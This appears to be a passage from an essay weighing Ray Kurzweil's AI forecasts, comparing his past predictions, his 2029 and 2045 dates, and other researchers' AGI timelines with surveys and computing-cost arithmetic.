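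In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu compared the records of well-known futurists, leaving out predictions too vague to grade. He scored Kurzweil at 7 per cent, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10. The people with the best records knew one subject in detail or made cautious claims. The programmer Steve Yegge got half of his predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan got all of his right, mostly by betting against other people's bold forecasts. Bold forecasters score low partly because a specific claim about the distant future can fail in many ways.

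Grading depends heavily on wording, which helps explain the gap between 86 and 7 per cent. Kurzweil graded his own ten-year forecasts and could count a technology as present if it merely existed. If a prediction said most people would use the technology, a stricter grader checks whether they did. Some of the 1999 forecasts can be checked with less room for argument.

| Forecast made in 1999 | What happened |
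|---|---|
| 2009: a $1,000 computer does 10¹² cps | True, with a good graphics card |
| 2009: the best supercomputer does 2 × 10¹⁶ cps | Reached by 2013; the best in 2009 was about eleven times slower |
| 2019: $1,000 buys 2 × 10¹⁶ cps | About a hundredfold short at 8-bit precision |
| 2009: people create most text by dictation | They still typed |
| 2019: displays in glasses and contact lenses are in routine use | People looked at phones |
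| 2019: people begin to have relationships with automated personalities | Rare in 2019, common a few years later |

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts were good over ten years and poor over twenty, roughly as one would expect from Farmer and Lafond's error estimates. His forecasts about products and habits were often wrong even when the technology worked. For example, speech recognition was good enough for dictation long before most people wanted to dictate in an open-plan office. His forecast of human-level AI is about capability, so it falls somewhere between the hardware forecasts and those about products and habits. The changes he expects to follow depend on what people choose to buy and allow.

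Kurzweil's medical predictions have been the most delayed. He expected a slimming drug by 2016, but it had not arrived by then. In interview remarks quoted by RIA Novosti, he expects to solve ageing in the next five to ten years.

Some critics suspect that Kurzweil's dates reflect wishful thinking. His father died of heart disease at 57, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes how the loss led him to look for a way to bring the dead back. The roboticist Pattie Maes noticed in the 1990s that colleagues tended to predict mind uploading for about the year they would turn seventy. But in 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of AI and found no such pattern. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. His motives may explain why he cares about the dates, but they aren't evidence of whether the dates are right.

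### The 2029 date in late 2026

Kurzweil recalls that after he published the date in 1999, Stanford University held a conference of about a thousand people, who thought human-level AI would take a century. Professional opinion slowly moved towards his date. The median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers and 2047 in a larger survey in 2023. On present evidence, Kurzweil's date was a better forecast than either median.

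AI has already passed some versions of the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at once. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine will pass a much harder version by 2029. In that version, three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the machine must fool at least two of the judges and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the people.

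AI has progressed most dramatically in mathematics. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares a 2023 model that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers with AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems. Patel expects AI research to go the same way, because it too rewards persistence and trying many ideas. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reply that each step of AI progress has cost more than the last. Mathematics also has an advantage over most work, because a computer can check a proof.

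Current forecasts differ partly because forecasters define human-level AI differently. Kurzweil now says that by 2029 a computer will be able to do anything a person can, and do it better and faster. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a lower bar, "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as an agent that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. His latest estimate is a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

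Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, says AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has suggested giving a system only what was known in 1911 and asking it to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he expects AGI within two to three years. The researcher Ege Erdil was more doubtful in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel published in November.

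| Forecaster | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | does the mental work people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Kurzweil | does anything a person can, and better | by 2029 |
| Erdil | better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | about 20% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | full automation | median 2040 |

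The date 2029 is now fairly cautious for Legg's target but still bold for Kurzweil's wording, because "anything" includes long projects with unclear goals and work that nobody can quickly check. AI is improving at both, but much less evenly than at mathematics. Legg and Hassabis work for a company that sells AI, though Legg has held roughly the same forecast for well over a decade.

### The arithmetic behind 2045

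Kahn reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, all said in 2026 that the Singularity had already started, while Hassabis spoke of its "foothills". Clark means the point at which AI speeds up science beyond what people can easily follow, whereas Kurzweil means a larger change, in which AI exceeds the combined intelligence of humanity and people merge with their machines. Kurzweil still dates that change to 2045, so the recent statements neither confirm nor contradict his forecast.

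Kurzweil bases his date on a calculation about hardware. In the 2005 book he estimates the capacity of all human brains at 10²⁶ cps, or 10¹⁶ for each of ten billion people. By the mid-2040s, he writes, $1,000 will buy that much computing power and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, so the machines built in a single year will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. At Epoch's current doubling time, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ operations per second until about 2090.

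Kurzweil also set an earlier milestone, expecting that in the early 2030s the computing power produced each year would equal that of all human brains. At the rate of sales in late 2025, a year's worth of AI chips can perform about 4 × 10²² operations per second, equal to four million brains by his estimate of one brain's computing power. Reaching the milestone would take another 2,400-fold increase. If sales kept growing as fast as they did from 2023 to 2025, they would reach it in about 2031, but buyers would then be spending some $80 trillion a year, well over half of what the world economy now produces. If spending stayed at its late-2025 level and only the chips improved, it would take until about 2045.
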